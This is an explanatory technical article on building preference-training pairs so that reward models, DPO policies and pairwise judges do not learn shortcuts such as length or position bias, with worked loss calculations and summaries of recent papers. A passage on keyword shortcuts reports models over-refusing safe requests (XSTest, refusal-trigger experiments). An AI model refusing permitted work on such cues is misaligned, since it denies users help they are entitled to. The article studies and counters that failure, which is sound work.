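# Designing preference training data so that models cannot rely on shortcuts

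## How models learn from preference pairs, and what a shortcut is

Preference training teaches a language model from comparisons. A developer takes a prompt, collects two responses to it, and asks an annotator (a person or another model) which is better. The prompt, the preferred response (the winner) and the rejected response (the loser) form a preference pair. Comparisons are popular partly because they are easy to collect. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that people can often judge which of two responses is better more easily than an expert can write a good one. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, while the later open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs.

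The label should reflect a particular relation between prompt and response, the intended relation, such as the response answering the question correctly. But other features of the data may also predict the label. If the preferred responses also happen to be longer or to come first, a model can fit the labels by counting words or by always choosing the first response. Such a rule is called a shortcut. Developers can discourage shortcuts by changing the training objective or the model, or by choosing, ordering and editing the pairs so that the shortcut no longer fits the labels.

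### Three kinds of learner

A reward model takes a prompt *x* and a single response *y* and outputs a score, r(x, y). Developers usually build one by adding a small linear layer to a language model, which converts the model's final internal state into the score. The training data contain only annotators' verdicts on pairs of responses, not correct scores for each response, so training needs a formula that converts two scores into the probability of a verdict.

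The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item *i* a hidden strength pᵢ > 0 and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Write each strength as e raised to the power of a score, divide through, and for two responses to the same prompt this becomes

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded verdicts probable, which means minimising the log loss

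−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner's score is 2 higher, and 2.13 when it is 2 lower. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore change the model most. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, not on the reason for it, so any property that raises winners' scores above losers' lowers the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with the prompt.

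The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. So under this loss, a word in the prompt cannot make one response preferred unless it interacts with some property of the responses, because on its own it adds the same amount to both scores.

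A judge or pairwise model reads both responses at once. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, trained a model that takes a prompt followed by two responses, labelled A and B, and outputs "A" or "B". The probability of "A" is used to estimate how likely response A is to be better. They preferred the pairwise format for its performance and flexibility, and they note that it includes the Bradley–Terry model as a special case. The judges in *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) write out a chain of reasoning before giving a verdict.

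The policy, meaning the language model whose responses the developer wants to improve, can also learn from the pairs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same Bradley–Terry loss but scores a response as β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], where π is the policy in training, π₀ is a frozen reference copy, and β sets how strongly training holds the policy near that copy. This score is an implicit reward, and it is high if the policy has become more likely to produce the response than the reference copy was. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the usual reinforcement-learning objective. The derivation also produces a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. Because DPO trains the policy itself as the reward model, a surface pattern that would mislead a reward model can mislead a DPO policy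 in the same way.

### Which learners can favour a slot

A model that scores responses separately never receives any information about display order. It computes r(x, a) and r(x, b), and the higher score wins regardless of which response the annotator saw first. The same holds for DPO. A pairwise judge, which reads both responses together, can be influenced by their order. For example, it could output "A" 70% of the time regardless of which response is in that position, and swapping the responses would then often change the winner. Whitehouse and colleagues call this position bias, and they describe judges that score one response at a time as "inherently consistent". A consistent judge can still rely on a shortcut, such as always preferring the longer response.

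A reward model that reads both responses in one input can respond to their order, whatever the model is called. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models that output a single number but read both responses inside one template. Because order could affect the scores, they built every pair in both orders and trained on the difference between the two scores. A constant bias towards the first slot adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out.

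Judges can also be biased by the order of other lists in the input, such as a list of possible scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave judges a single text and a list of five score descriptions, and rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 28% of the time. Response order could not have caused these differences, because the judges had only one response to read.

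### What makes a rule a shortcut

The term "shortcut" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* sorts decision rules by which examples they work on. Some rules work only on the training examples. Shortcuts, as the paper defines them, also work on new examples from the same source but fail when the examples change in a systematic way. A few rules keep working even after such a change.

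In one toy example, researchers trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures laid out in the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and location. It had learned to classify the pictures by location, and nothing in the training pictures showed that this was wrong.

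For preference data, it helps to define a shortcut as a rule that predicts the training labels without using the intended relation. Under this definition, a rule can be a shortcut before anyone has built a test that it fails. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe the symptom in reward models as high accuracy on pairs like the training pairs and much lower accuracy on pairs where the winners no longer share the property the shortcut uses, such as agreement with the user.

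A core feature is a property that makes a response better for the prompt. A surface feature can predict the label without making the response better. Length is the best-known surface feature. *DynaCF* (2026) adds formatting patterns, markers of confidence and template-like expressions, and Liu and colleagues mention emojis and stock openings. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction precise by assuming that human preferences stay the same when the surface features change and the core features are held fixed.

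Taken literally, that assumption is often false. Annotators may really like longer answers, and Moya and colleagues concede that surface features can influence them. They call such features spurious because the features are not meant to determine how the policy behaves later. So the distinction between core and surface features is partly the dataset builder's decision, and it also depends on the prompt. Length is a surface feature for "Why is the sky blue?" and a core feature for "Explain in one sentence why the sky is blue", so a model that had learned to ignore length altogether would also be wrong.

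### The 80% example

Liu and colleagues give the simplest case. Suppose the winner is longer than the loser in 80% of pairs. A rule that counts tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and picks the longer response is then right 80% of the time, even though it uses nothing from the prompt and only the length of the responses.

Suppose the longer response is preferred in 80% of pairs, and a reward model using only length scores it a fixed amount *d* above the shorter one. The model's average loss is −0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d), which is smallest when σ(d) = 0.8, at d ≈ 1.39. The loss there is about 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores all responses equally, so length alone removes more than a quarter of the starting loss. The model would also be about 80% accurate on a held-out test set from the same source.

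Real reward models often score in this range. Kumar and colleagues trained seven on pairs from an online legal-advice forum, using upvotes as labels, and the models agreed with those labels on 71% to 82% of pairs. These scores don't show that the models were counting words, but an accuracy of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial rule would score on the same pairs.

### Measuring what part of the input gives away

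A partial-input baseline measures how well one part of the input predicts the label. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes cutting every training and test example down to that part, training a new model from scratch on the reduced data, and testing it. For preference data, the natural choice is to delete the prompts and keep the two responses. Chance accuracy is 50%, and anything above that shows how well the responses alone predict the label.

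The method came from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. On SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, Feng and colleagues' classifier reached 70% accuracy from the hypothesis alone, compared with 88% from the full input, even though nobody should be able to answer without the premise.

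A high score from the baseline proves that the labels can be predicted in an unintended way, but a low score doesn't rule this out. When Feng and colleagues gave the same classifier one more word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose to 74.6%, and it solved 15% of the examples that had looked hard. They also built artificial datasets with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis. The two words together reveal the label, so a classifier that sees both sentences can predict it easily, but one that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis does no better than chance. A preference dataset could have a similar hidden pattern, for instance if the preferred responses tend to repeat words from the prompt.

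A response-only model that beats 50% may be detecting real quality as well as shortcuts, because some responses are bad under any prompt, such as those that are gibberish or contain a visible arithmetic error. The baseline also describes only the dataset. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) stresses that it does not show whether a model that sees the full input relies on the pattern.

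### Trivial rules, sorted by what they look at

Shortcuts fall into rough groups according to the part of the input they use. A position rule uses only the slot in which a response appears. Other rules use the response without the prompt, and may draw on anything in the text, including a blend of wording and style that nobody could name. Within this group, surface-feature rules use properties that a designer can name and measure, such as length, and can therefore balance across winners and losers. Nobody can balance a property they haven't identified, so to guard against the remaining rules the designer has to make the better response depend on the prompt. For example, in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, a language model receives several responses and writes a new prompt that only a chosen one fits.

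A keyword rule depends on words in the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the rule must also refer to a feature of the response, as in "if the prompt contains *kill*, prefer the refusal". *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested for such rules with 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts made by small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe questions.

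Even harmless wording can become a cue. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, removed the harmful part of harmful training requests, leaving phrases like "Can you help me" and ordinary events like making a video. Before training, a version of Llama 3 refused under 4% of these leftovers. After training only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all of them. The experiment used single target responses rather than preference pairs, but a model could learn the same rule from a preference dataset in which the refusal wins whenever such wording appears.

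| What the rule looks at | Example | Learners that can use it | Data design aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a response | "Choose the first one" | Judges and other models that read both responses together | Swap augmentation: show each pair in both orders, with the label following the preferred response |
| The response without the prompt | "Choose the one that sounds like a typical winner" | All three | Polarity flipping: keep the responses and reverse the prompt, question or criterion so that the other one wins; mismatched prompts: add responses written for other prompts |
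| A surface feature | "Choose the longer one" | All three | Counterbalancing: make the feature equally common among winners and losers; counterfactual augmentation: add edited copies with one property changed; tie pairs: add equally good responses that differ in the feature |
| A keyword in the prompt | "If the prompt mentions killing, choose the refusal" | All three | Contrast sets: keep the keyword and edit the prompt slightly so that the correct response changes |

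Each design removes only the shortcut it targets. Showing every pair in both orders lowers the accuracy of the rule "choose the first one" to 50%, but it doesn't change which response is longer, so the token counter still scores 80%.

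## Why more data of the same kind does not remove a shortcut

A reward model that picks the longer response can keep doing so after its developer adds more pairs from the same annotators and response generator. The longer response will win about as often in the new pairs as in the old ones, so a rule that counts tokens will fit a million pairs as well as it fitted ten thousand. Moya and colleagues state this as a theorem about preference training, but it holds under narrower conditions than they suggest. The exceptions show which faults in a dataset make a shortcut permanent.

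### A policy simple enough to solve

Moya and colleagues simplify the policy so that they can calculate what it learns. They represent each response y to a prompt x as a list of numbers φ(x, y), one per feature. Some features are core and others are surface (they write "causal" and "spurious"). The policy is log-linear, meaning it gives each response a probability proportional to e^(θ·φ(x, y)), where θ holds one weight per feature and θ·φ is the weighted sum. Training can change the weights but not the features.

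For each preference pair, let Δφ = φ(x, winner) − φ(x, loser). If θ now stands for the change in the weights since the reference copy, the DPO loss on one pair is

−log σ(β θ·Δφ),

which is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. A linear reward model is the special case with β = 1 and a reference copy whose weights are all zero, so the same analysis covers it.

Two averages over the data determine the answer. The first, μ, is the average of Δφ, so its entry for length is positive if winners are longer on average. The second, Σ, is the average of the matrix Δφ Δφᵀ. Its diagonal entries measure how much the two responses in a pair typically differ on each feature. Its off-diagonal entries measure how strongly differences on two features go together, so a positive entry for correctness and length means the more correct response in a pair tends to be the longer one.

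Each pair pushes the weights in the direction β(1 − σ(β θ·Δφ))Δφ. While the score gaps are small, σ(z) is close to ½ + z/4, with an error below 0.02 for z between −1 and 1. Substituting this and averaging over all pairs gives a push of

(β/2)μ − (β²/4)Σθ.

Training comes to rest where the push is zero, which is where

Σθ = (2/β)μ.

At the first step θ is zero, so the second term is zero and the weights move in the direction of μ. Any surface feature that winners have more of than losers gains weight immediately. The second term then grows and corrects for overlap between features, which may or may not bring the surface weight back to zero.

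### Mean bias and correlation leakage

With one core feature (c) and one surface feature (s), the equation solves to

θ_s = (2/β) × (Σ_cc μ_s − Σ_cs μ_c) / (Σ_cc Σ_ss − Σ_cs²).

The two terms in the numerator are the two channels that Moya and colleagues identify. The first is mean bias, where winners have more of the surface feature than losers do. The second is correlation leakage, where differences in the surface feature correlate with differences in the core feature, and some of the weight meant for the core feature ends up on the surface one. Either channel can work without the other.

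To see how they interact, suppose β = 1, both features have a second moment of 1 (Σ_cc = Σ_ss = 1), the two features overlap by half (Σ_cs = 0.5), and winners lead on the core feature by an average of μ_c = 0.04. Only the winners' average lead on the surface feature is left to vary.

| Winners' average surface lead, μ_s | Core weight | Surface weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.067 | 0.027 |
| 0.02 | 0.080 | 0 |
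| 0 | 0.107 | −0.053 |

The leads are small on purpose, so that the linear approximation is safe: in the first row the typical score gap is about 0.08.

The surface weight is zero when winners lead by 0.02 on the surface feature, not when they lead by zero. In these data, a response that is one unit better on the core feature is on average half a unit higher on the surface feature. Winners lead by 0.04 on the core feature, which by itself accounts for a surface lead of 0.02. If the surface lead is larger, the model fits the excess by rewarding the surface feature. If it is smaller, the model penalises the surface feature. For example, if better responses tend to be longer but winners are no longer than losers, the shorter response must win more often among pairs of similar quality, and the model fits that pattern by penalising length.

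A developer who adjusts a dataset until winners and losers have the same average length can overcorrect. Setting the average difference μ_s to zero while the correlation with the core features, Σ_cs, stays at 0.5 changes the surface weight from 0.027 to −0.053, which is about twice as large and has the opposite sign. A zero average difference is the right target only if the surface and core features are also uncorrelated.

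### What extra pairs change

More data makes the estimated surface weight more precise. With *n* pairs, its standard error in this example is about 2.3/√n. In the first row, 10,000 pairs give 0.027 plus or minus 0.023, so a model might happen to learn almost no surface weight. A million pairs give 0.027 plus or minus 0.002, so the model certainly learns the shortcut. In the second row, the same increase shrinks an accidental surface weight towards zero. Extra pairs take the model closer to the population optimum, the solution it would reach with unlimited data from the same source, so they help only if that optimum is good.

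Moya and colleagues separate the two effects. Call the training distribution P and the deployment distribution Q, and measure how far the trained model falls short of the best possible model under Q. The shortfall is the sum of two terms:

- The shift term is the gap under Q between the best weights for Q and the best weights for P. The sample size does not appear in it.
- The estimation term is the gap under Q between the best weights for P and the weights that the model learned from *n* pairs. Apart from a small contribution from regularisation, their bound on it falls in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data makes it about ten times smaller.

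A surface weight is not always harmful. If the core statistics stay the same, the objective changes between training and deployment by roughly (β/2) × θ_s × (the change in μ_s), which is zero if the surface feature behaves as it did in training. Suppose instead that the surface lead in the first row reverses, from 0.03 to −0.03. The winners' average lead in score then drops by almost half, from 0.0035 to 0.0019, and no number of extra pairs from P would have prevented this.

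In the clearest measurement, Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial preference pairs and tested it with the surface correlations reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25%, below the 50% that guessing would give, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

### How much rests on the word "generically"

By the theorem, if μ_s or Σ_cs is not zero, the optimum "generically" gives the surface features some weight. In the footnote's definition, this means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a random draw of μ and Σ would hit one with probability zero. The middle row of the table is one of these exceptions, and it looks like a coincidence.

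But μ depends on how annotators choose, so it isn't random. If they ignore the surface feature and choose between two responses by a Bradley–Terry rule with a core weight of 0.08, then for small score gaps μ = ½Σ × (0.08, 0) = (0.04, 0.02), which is exactly the middle row. The lead of 0.02 arises because annotators respond to quality, and quality is correlated with length.

This holds without the linear approximation. The log loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. If the true probabilities follow a Bradley–Terry rule on the core features and the model can represent that rule, it can match them exactly with zero weight on the surface features. This solution is unique if no feature is an exact combination of the others. The best weights are then the same for P and Q, the shift term is zero, and more data of the same kind does remove the shortcut.

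In a post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, Moya and colleagues write that the trained model will put weight on surface features even under assumptions that should favour the developer: the utility function is linear, no combination of surface features correlates perfectly with the core ones, no label points the wrong way, and the data are unlimited. If this is read as covering every dataset that meets those conditions, it is a much stronger claim than the theorem, which allows exceptions, including one that covers a natural way for labels to arise.

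The assumption that labels always favor the better response conflicts with the Bradley–Terry model, in which annotators sometimes prefer the worse one. With perfectly accurate labels, logistic regression has no finite optimum, because once the weights rank every pair correctly, doubling them always lowers the loss. The final weights therefore depend on what stops their growth, which could be a penalty, a cap on their size, or the end of training. These limits tend to leave weight on surface features, but this is due more to the training procedure than to the theorem.

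Moya and colleagues correctly note that their theory does not require Bradley–Terry annotators, since it uses only the statistics of the feature differences. For the same reason, the theory alone does not show in advance whether a given dataset is an exception. That requires examining how the labels arose and what the model can represent.

### What makes the surface weight permanent

If annotators prefer the longer of two equally good answers, length is part of the rule that generated the labels, and a model that fits the labels perfectly will use it. With more data, the model learns the annotators' bias more precisely. Moya and colleagues include this case in the appendix to their paper, where they describe the labels in their linear experiments as depending on the full feature difference, including the surface part. In one set of runs, the features are independent of each other, but the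 simulated annotator uses both surface and non-surface features. Those runs violate the paper's own assumption that changing a surface feature leaves human preferences unchanged.

A reader described the realistic version of this problem in the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*. If annotators label by what looks good at a glance, which correlates at perhaps 0.8 with what is good, the model should put nearly all its weight on looking good at a glance, because nothing predicts the labels better. The reply accepted this description. This explanation doesn't depend on a theorem, and it probably describes the most common way that shortcuts arise from human preference data.

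**Core features that the model cannot represent.** In the middle row of the table, the annotators use only the core feature. If the model cannot detect that feature, the surface feature becomes a stand-in for it, and the surface feature's weight rises from zero to 0.04 even though the labels are as good as before. A small reward model is in this position if it cannot check a proof but can detect that correct proofs tend to be longer and better organised.

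More data can also fail to remove a shortcut when the model detects the core feature, but less accurately than the surface one. This seems to be what happened in the neural network experiment. Moya and colleagues generated each response from a hidden quality score *q* and labelled the pairs according to *q*. The network saw only a scrambled mixture of ten core features, each carrying noise as large as the typical variation in *q*, together with surface features that included a single shortcut value. Taken at face value, the listed settings make the shortcut equal to 6*q* plus noise of 0.15. Averaging the ten core features would then recover *q* with an error of about 0.32, while the shortcut alone would recover it with an error of 0.025, so a statistician given the same inputs would also rely on the shortcut. The flat 25% is good evidence that more data cannot help when a surface feature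 is the better measurement of quality, but weak evidence about cases where the core features are easy to read.

Selecting pairs after seeing their labels can introduce a bias against length. Suppose that longer responses win 80% of the time only because they are better, and that a curator worried about length bias keeps just one in four of the pairs in which the longer response won. The longer response now wins half the time, but at any given level of quality its odds of winning are a quarter of what they were, which lowers its log-odds by 1.39. A reward model that fits these data will penalise length, for the same reason as in the last row of the table. If the 80% had come purely from annotators liking long answers, the same filter would have cancelled the bias exactly. The counts of longer and shorter winners are the same in both cases, so the curator cannot use them to tell which case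 applies.

Stopping training early or penalising large weights can leave some weight on the surface feature even when its final weight should be zero. The first training step moves the weights along μ, which is (0.04, 0.02) in the middle row, so the surface feature starts with half the weight of the core feature. A short training run removes only part of that weight. A penalty on large weights has a similar effect, because it penalises two moderate weights on overlapping features less than one large weight on the core feature. If the penalty adds 1 to each diagonal entry of Σ, the core feature's weight in the middle row falls from 0.080 to 0.037, and the surface feature's weight rises from 0 to 0.011.

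One of Moya and colleagues' simulations may show a model picking up surface weight early and then slowly losing it. The simulated annotator used only core features, but these were correlated with the surface features. Over 15,000 training steps on 10,000 pairs, the model's surface weights rose past the predicted value, then drifted down but ended above it. Moya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to score gaps that had grown too large for the linear approximation. The path would also fit a model whose early surface weights were still falling towards zero when training ended.

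Another of their simulations is harder to explain. According to the listed settings, the labels depend only on core features, which have a correlation of 0.75 with the surface features. The penalty is very light, and the overall size of the weights is capped at 1. When the surface features changed sign at test time, accuracy levelled off just below chance, even with 50,000 training pairs. A cap can shift some weight onto surface features, but if each surface feature follows one core feature, it should receive at most three quarters of that core feature's weight, which is too little to push accuracy below 50%. The listed rule may not fully describe the labels, since the same appendix elsewhere has them depend on both kinds of feature.

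### When the features never separate

In all these cases the surface and core features overlap only partly, so the data contain some pairs that distinguish them. Liu and colleagues consider the case where there are no such pairs. They model the preference label as depending on a quality signal *S*, which reflects how well a response meets the needs of the prompt, and possibly on an artifact *A*, which depends on the responses alone. According to their proposition, ordinary reward model training sometimes cannot distinguish the case where the artifact influences the label from the case where it doesn't.

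The proof takes the extreme case in which quality *S* and the artifact *A* are perfectly correlated, for example with *A* always equal to 2*S*. A rule with weight 3 on quality and 0 on the artifact gives 3*S*. A rule with weight 1 on each gives *S* + 2*S*, which is also 3*S*. The two rules therefore assign the same probability to every label in the dataset, and no number of pairs from this source can favour one over the other. Their scores differ only when *A* is not equal to 2*S*, which never happens in these pairs.

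This is a different failure from a biased optimum. When annotators favour long answers, the wrong rule fits the data best. Under perfect correlation, the right and wrong rules fit equally well, so the outcome depends on accidents such as the starting weights. Moya and colleagues also give an example of this in an appendix on reward models. Among the comparisons with a definite winner, one core feature and the surface feature always change by the same amount. The true weights are 0.1 and 0, but the comparisons determine only their sum. Gradient descent that starts from zero updates both weights identically, so it would give each feature a weight of 0.05.

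Exact equality is rare in real responses, but near-equality causes a similar problem. In the paper's language model experiment, a small Llama model chose between two hotels, and the labels followed a utility computed from properties such as price, distance and star rating. Surface details such as building age and lobby size had a 0.99 correlation with that utility. After one pass over 5,000 pairs, the model chose correctly on 92% of similar pairs, but on only 64% of pairs where that correlation was reversed. A model that had learned only the utility would have scored the same on both.

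More data could have helped here, since a correlation of 0.99 leaves some room to separate the features, but the amount needed is large. In the two-feature example, when the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.99, it takes about 38 times as many pairs to estimate the surface weight equally well. Most of those pairs would do almost nothing to separate the features. If the feature differences are normally distributed, the better response scores lower on the surface feature in a third of pairs at a correlation of 0.5, but in fewer than one in twenty at 0.99. Deliberately writing pairs in which the better response scores lower is far more efficient than waiting for them to turn up.

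## Balancing the order in which responses are shown

Position is much easier to control than length, because a developer can put either response in a pair first, whereas separating length from quality requires finding or writing pairs in which the shorter response is better. Only models that read both responses together can directly learn to favor a position, but order can also influence the labelers, and their labels can pass that influence on to any kind of model trained on them.

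Position bias may come from the training pairs or from the base model. If a script always writes the winner into slot A, a judge that always outputs "A" matches every label. If the winner is in slot A in 70% of pairs, a judge that fits the data well adds about 0.85 to the log-odds of slot A. A language model may also favour one slot before preference training begins, in which case balanced data has to correct that bias as well as avoid adding one.

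A simple model separates a judge's preference between two responses from the effect of their order. Let Δ be the judge's preference for the winner over the loser, in log-odds, and let *b* be the bonus the judge gives to whichever response comes first. The log-odds of choosing the winner are Δ + *b* when the winner comes first and Δ − *b* when it comes second. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this model, which is the Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for display order, and estimates a separate *b* for each judge.

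### Three controls during training

The developer can randomise the order once per pair, so that the preferred response has a 50% chance of coming first. Over 10,000 pairs, always choosing the first response will then have an accuracy within about one point of 50%, but small groups of pairs can still be unbalanced. Among 100 pairs about tax law, for example, there is about a 3% chance that the preferred response comes first at least 60 times. A dataset with hundreds of topics will probably contain several like this, and a large model could learn to choose the first response on those topics. Drawing a new order on each pass through the data reduces this risk.

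Swap augmentation includes each pair in the data twice, once in each order. The rule "choose the first one" is then right on one copy and wrong on the other, so it scores exactly 50% within every topic as well as overall. The same holds for "choose the first one if the prompt mentions tax", because both copies have the same prompt. Swap augmentation doubles the computation per pass through the data. The developer also has to keep both copies together in either the training or the test data, and correct any written reasoning that refers to "Response A".

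The average log loss on the two copies is

−½ log σ(Δ + *b*) − ½ log σ(Δ − *b*),

which is smallest at *b* = 0 for any value of Δ. With Δ = 1, a bonus of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.41. With Δ = 4, the same bonus raises it only from 0.018 to 0.028, so pairs with an obvious winner do little to remove the bias.

**Rewarding the judge only when it is right in both orders.** Judges that write out their reasoning often learn by reinforcement, earning a reward for each correct verdict. Their average reward over the two orders is the average of two probabilities, not of their logarithms. If Δ = 1, a position bonus of 1 lowers that average from 73% to 69%, so training discourages the bias. But if the judge ranks the pair wrongly, with Δ = −1, the same bonus raises the average from 27% to 31%. Training on swapped pairs with an ordinary accuracy reward therefore encourages position bias on the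 pairs that the judge gets wrong.

A reward that requires both verdicts to be correct fixes this. The chance of earning it is the product of the two probabilities, which is always largest at *b* = 0. In the case with Δ = −1, the bonus now lowers the expected reward from 7.2% to 6.0%. The table compares four judges, assuming the two verdicts are independent.

| Judge | Correct, winner first | Correct, winner second | Average | Correct in both |
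|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Δ = 1, no position bonus | 73% | 73% | 73% | 53% |
| Δ = 1, position bonus of 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 26% |

If the reward is averaged over both orders, a judge that always picks the first response does as well as one that guesses. It does worse than guessing if the reward requires the right answer in both orders. But a strongly biased judge seldom gets this stricter reward, so it has little to learn from. For example, a judge that is right 95% of the time in one order and 5% in the other succeeds in fewer than one attempt in twenty.

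Whitehouse and colleagues train the pairwise version of J1 on both orders of each response pair and add rewards based on consistency. Their pointwise version, which scores each response separately, still gave the correct verdict in both orders on a larger share of examples. If the application allows separate scoring, it may be simpler to use that than to train a pairwise judge to give the same verdict in either order.

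### What averaging over both orders cancels

Swapping also works without any training if a developer asks a judge about the same two responses in both orders and combines the answers. In the model above, the log-odds for a given response are Δ + *b* when it comes first and Δ − *b* when it comes second. Their average is Δ, and half their difference is *b*. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove an equivalent result in *BayesJudge* and point out that preference and bias cannot be separated using a single order, which gives only their sum.

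Averaging probabilities is less exact. When Δ = 1 and *b* = 2, the judge picks the better response 95% of the time in one order and 27% in the other, which averages to 61%, while a judge with the same preference and no bias would pick it 73% of the time. Cai and colleagues prove that averaging always keeps the right winner but shrinks the probabilities towards 50%. The averaged probabilities also don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so a reward model trained on them as soft labels generally can't fit all of them exactly, although the approximation may be close when the bias is small.

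Many judges output only a letter. If such a judge always picks the more likely option, its choice changes with the order whenever |*b*| > |Δ|, and the two conflicting verdicts amount to a tie. How often a judge's choice flips therefore depends on how close the responses are as well as on how biased the judge is, so a flip rate measured on one dataset may not hold on another.

Averaging over both orders cancels the position bias only if the first slot gives the same bonus to either response, though that bonus can vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose that being shown first adds 2 to the log-odds of a long response but only 0.5 to those of a short one, and that the judge otherwise favours the short one by 0.5. The log-odds for the long response are −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 when it comes first and −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 when it comes second. The average is 0.25, so the long response wins. Averaging has turned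 part of the position bias into a length bias, and swapping the same two responses again would not reveal it.

Swapping responses after labeling also cannot repair labels collected in one order, so the order has to be balanced when the annotator reads the responses. Suppose an AI annotator with *b* = 1 always sees responses from model M first and equally good responses from model N second. M wins 73% of the time. If the developer then shuffles or duplicates the pairs for training, the position rule's accuracy falls to 50%, but M still wins 73% of the time. M's distinctive style therefore predicts the label, and even a reward model that scores responses separately can learn this shortcut.

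Cai and colleagues tested a version of this problem on over 410,000 real verdicts from 21 AI judges, which saw every comparison in both orders. They fitted statistical models that predicted human preferences between chatbots. In one test, they used five order-sensitive judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-Small 3.2, to compare a balanced display with a one-sided display that swapped only 5% of comparisons. Under the one-sided display, a method that pooled all verdicts and ignored order became much worse at predicting held-out human choices. Methods that estimated a *b* for each judge stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges that responded only to position. The researchers did not train any judges, so the experiment is evidence about how to collect and combine labels. These results support balancing the display or, failing that, recording the order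 and modelling it.

If the order is recorded, position bias can sometimes be estimated even when no pair appears twice. For example, if response 1 is compared with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 1, once each, the log-odds can be added around the ring. The quality differences sum to zero. Each comparison also contributes a position term of +*b* or −*b*, and three such terms cannot cancel, so the bias can be calculated from the total. Cai and colleagues give the general condition, which covers larger sets of comparisons. In practice the verdicts are letters rather than log-odds, so a reliable estimate takes many comparisons. It also requires *b* to stay the same throughout.

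### How often order changes the verdict

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest recent measurements of order bias. Four language models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, with the summaries held to the same length. Four judges (GPT-OSS-120b, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini) then compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to choose a winner each time. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same slot twice, and so changed its preferred summary, in as few as 24% of pairs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in as many as 53%. All four judges date from 2024 or 2025, so the results may not describe the strongest current models.

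A judge that chose at random would pick the same slot in both orders for 50% of pairs, so the flip rate alone cannot separate bias from noise. The direction of the flips can, because random choices would favour each slot about equally. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot in both orders 52 times as often as it chose the second in both. When the article came after the summaries, the same judge favoured the second slot by 3.6 to 1. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the slot next to the article. A judge trained to ignore order in one template could therefore become biased again in another, so a test should vary the template too.

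Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can barely tell the summaries apart. That fits the formula, because even a modest bonus can determine the choice when Δ is small. Their similarity measurements add little support, though. Pairs that flipped were negligibly more alike than pairs that did not (0.876 against 0.868, where 1 means the same direction in an embedding space). Nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases, so similarity varied little and an effect would have been hard to detect.

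Letting the judge answer "Equal" and asking it to reflect on each criterion first cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Part of that reduction may come from abstaining, because the measure counts "Equal" in both orders as agreement, so a judge that always answered "Equal" would show no disagreement.

In BayesJudge, Zhang and colleagues estimate position bias separately for each judge. Their best-known numbers come from a simulation with one unbiased judge and one that favoured the first slot, for which the method recovered biases of 0.01 and 1.40. On their scale, a judge with a bias of 1.40 would pick the first of two equally good responses in 94% of its decided verdicts. The estimate was clearly wrong when they used only one order instead of both. They also found systematic order effects in GPT-4o-mini on real news summaries, but the 1.40 does not measure how biased real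 judges are.

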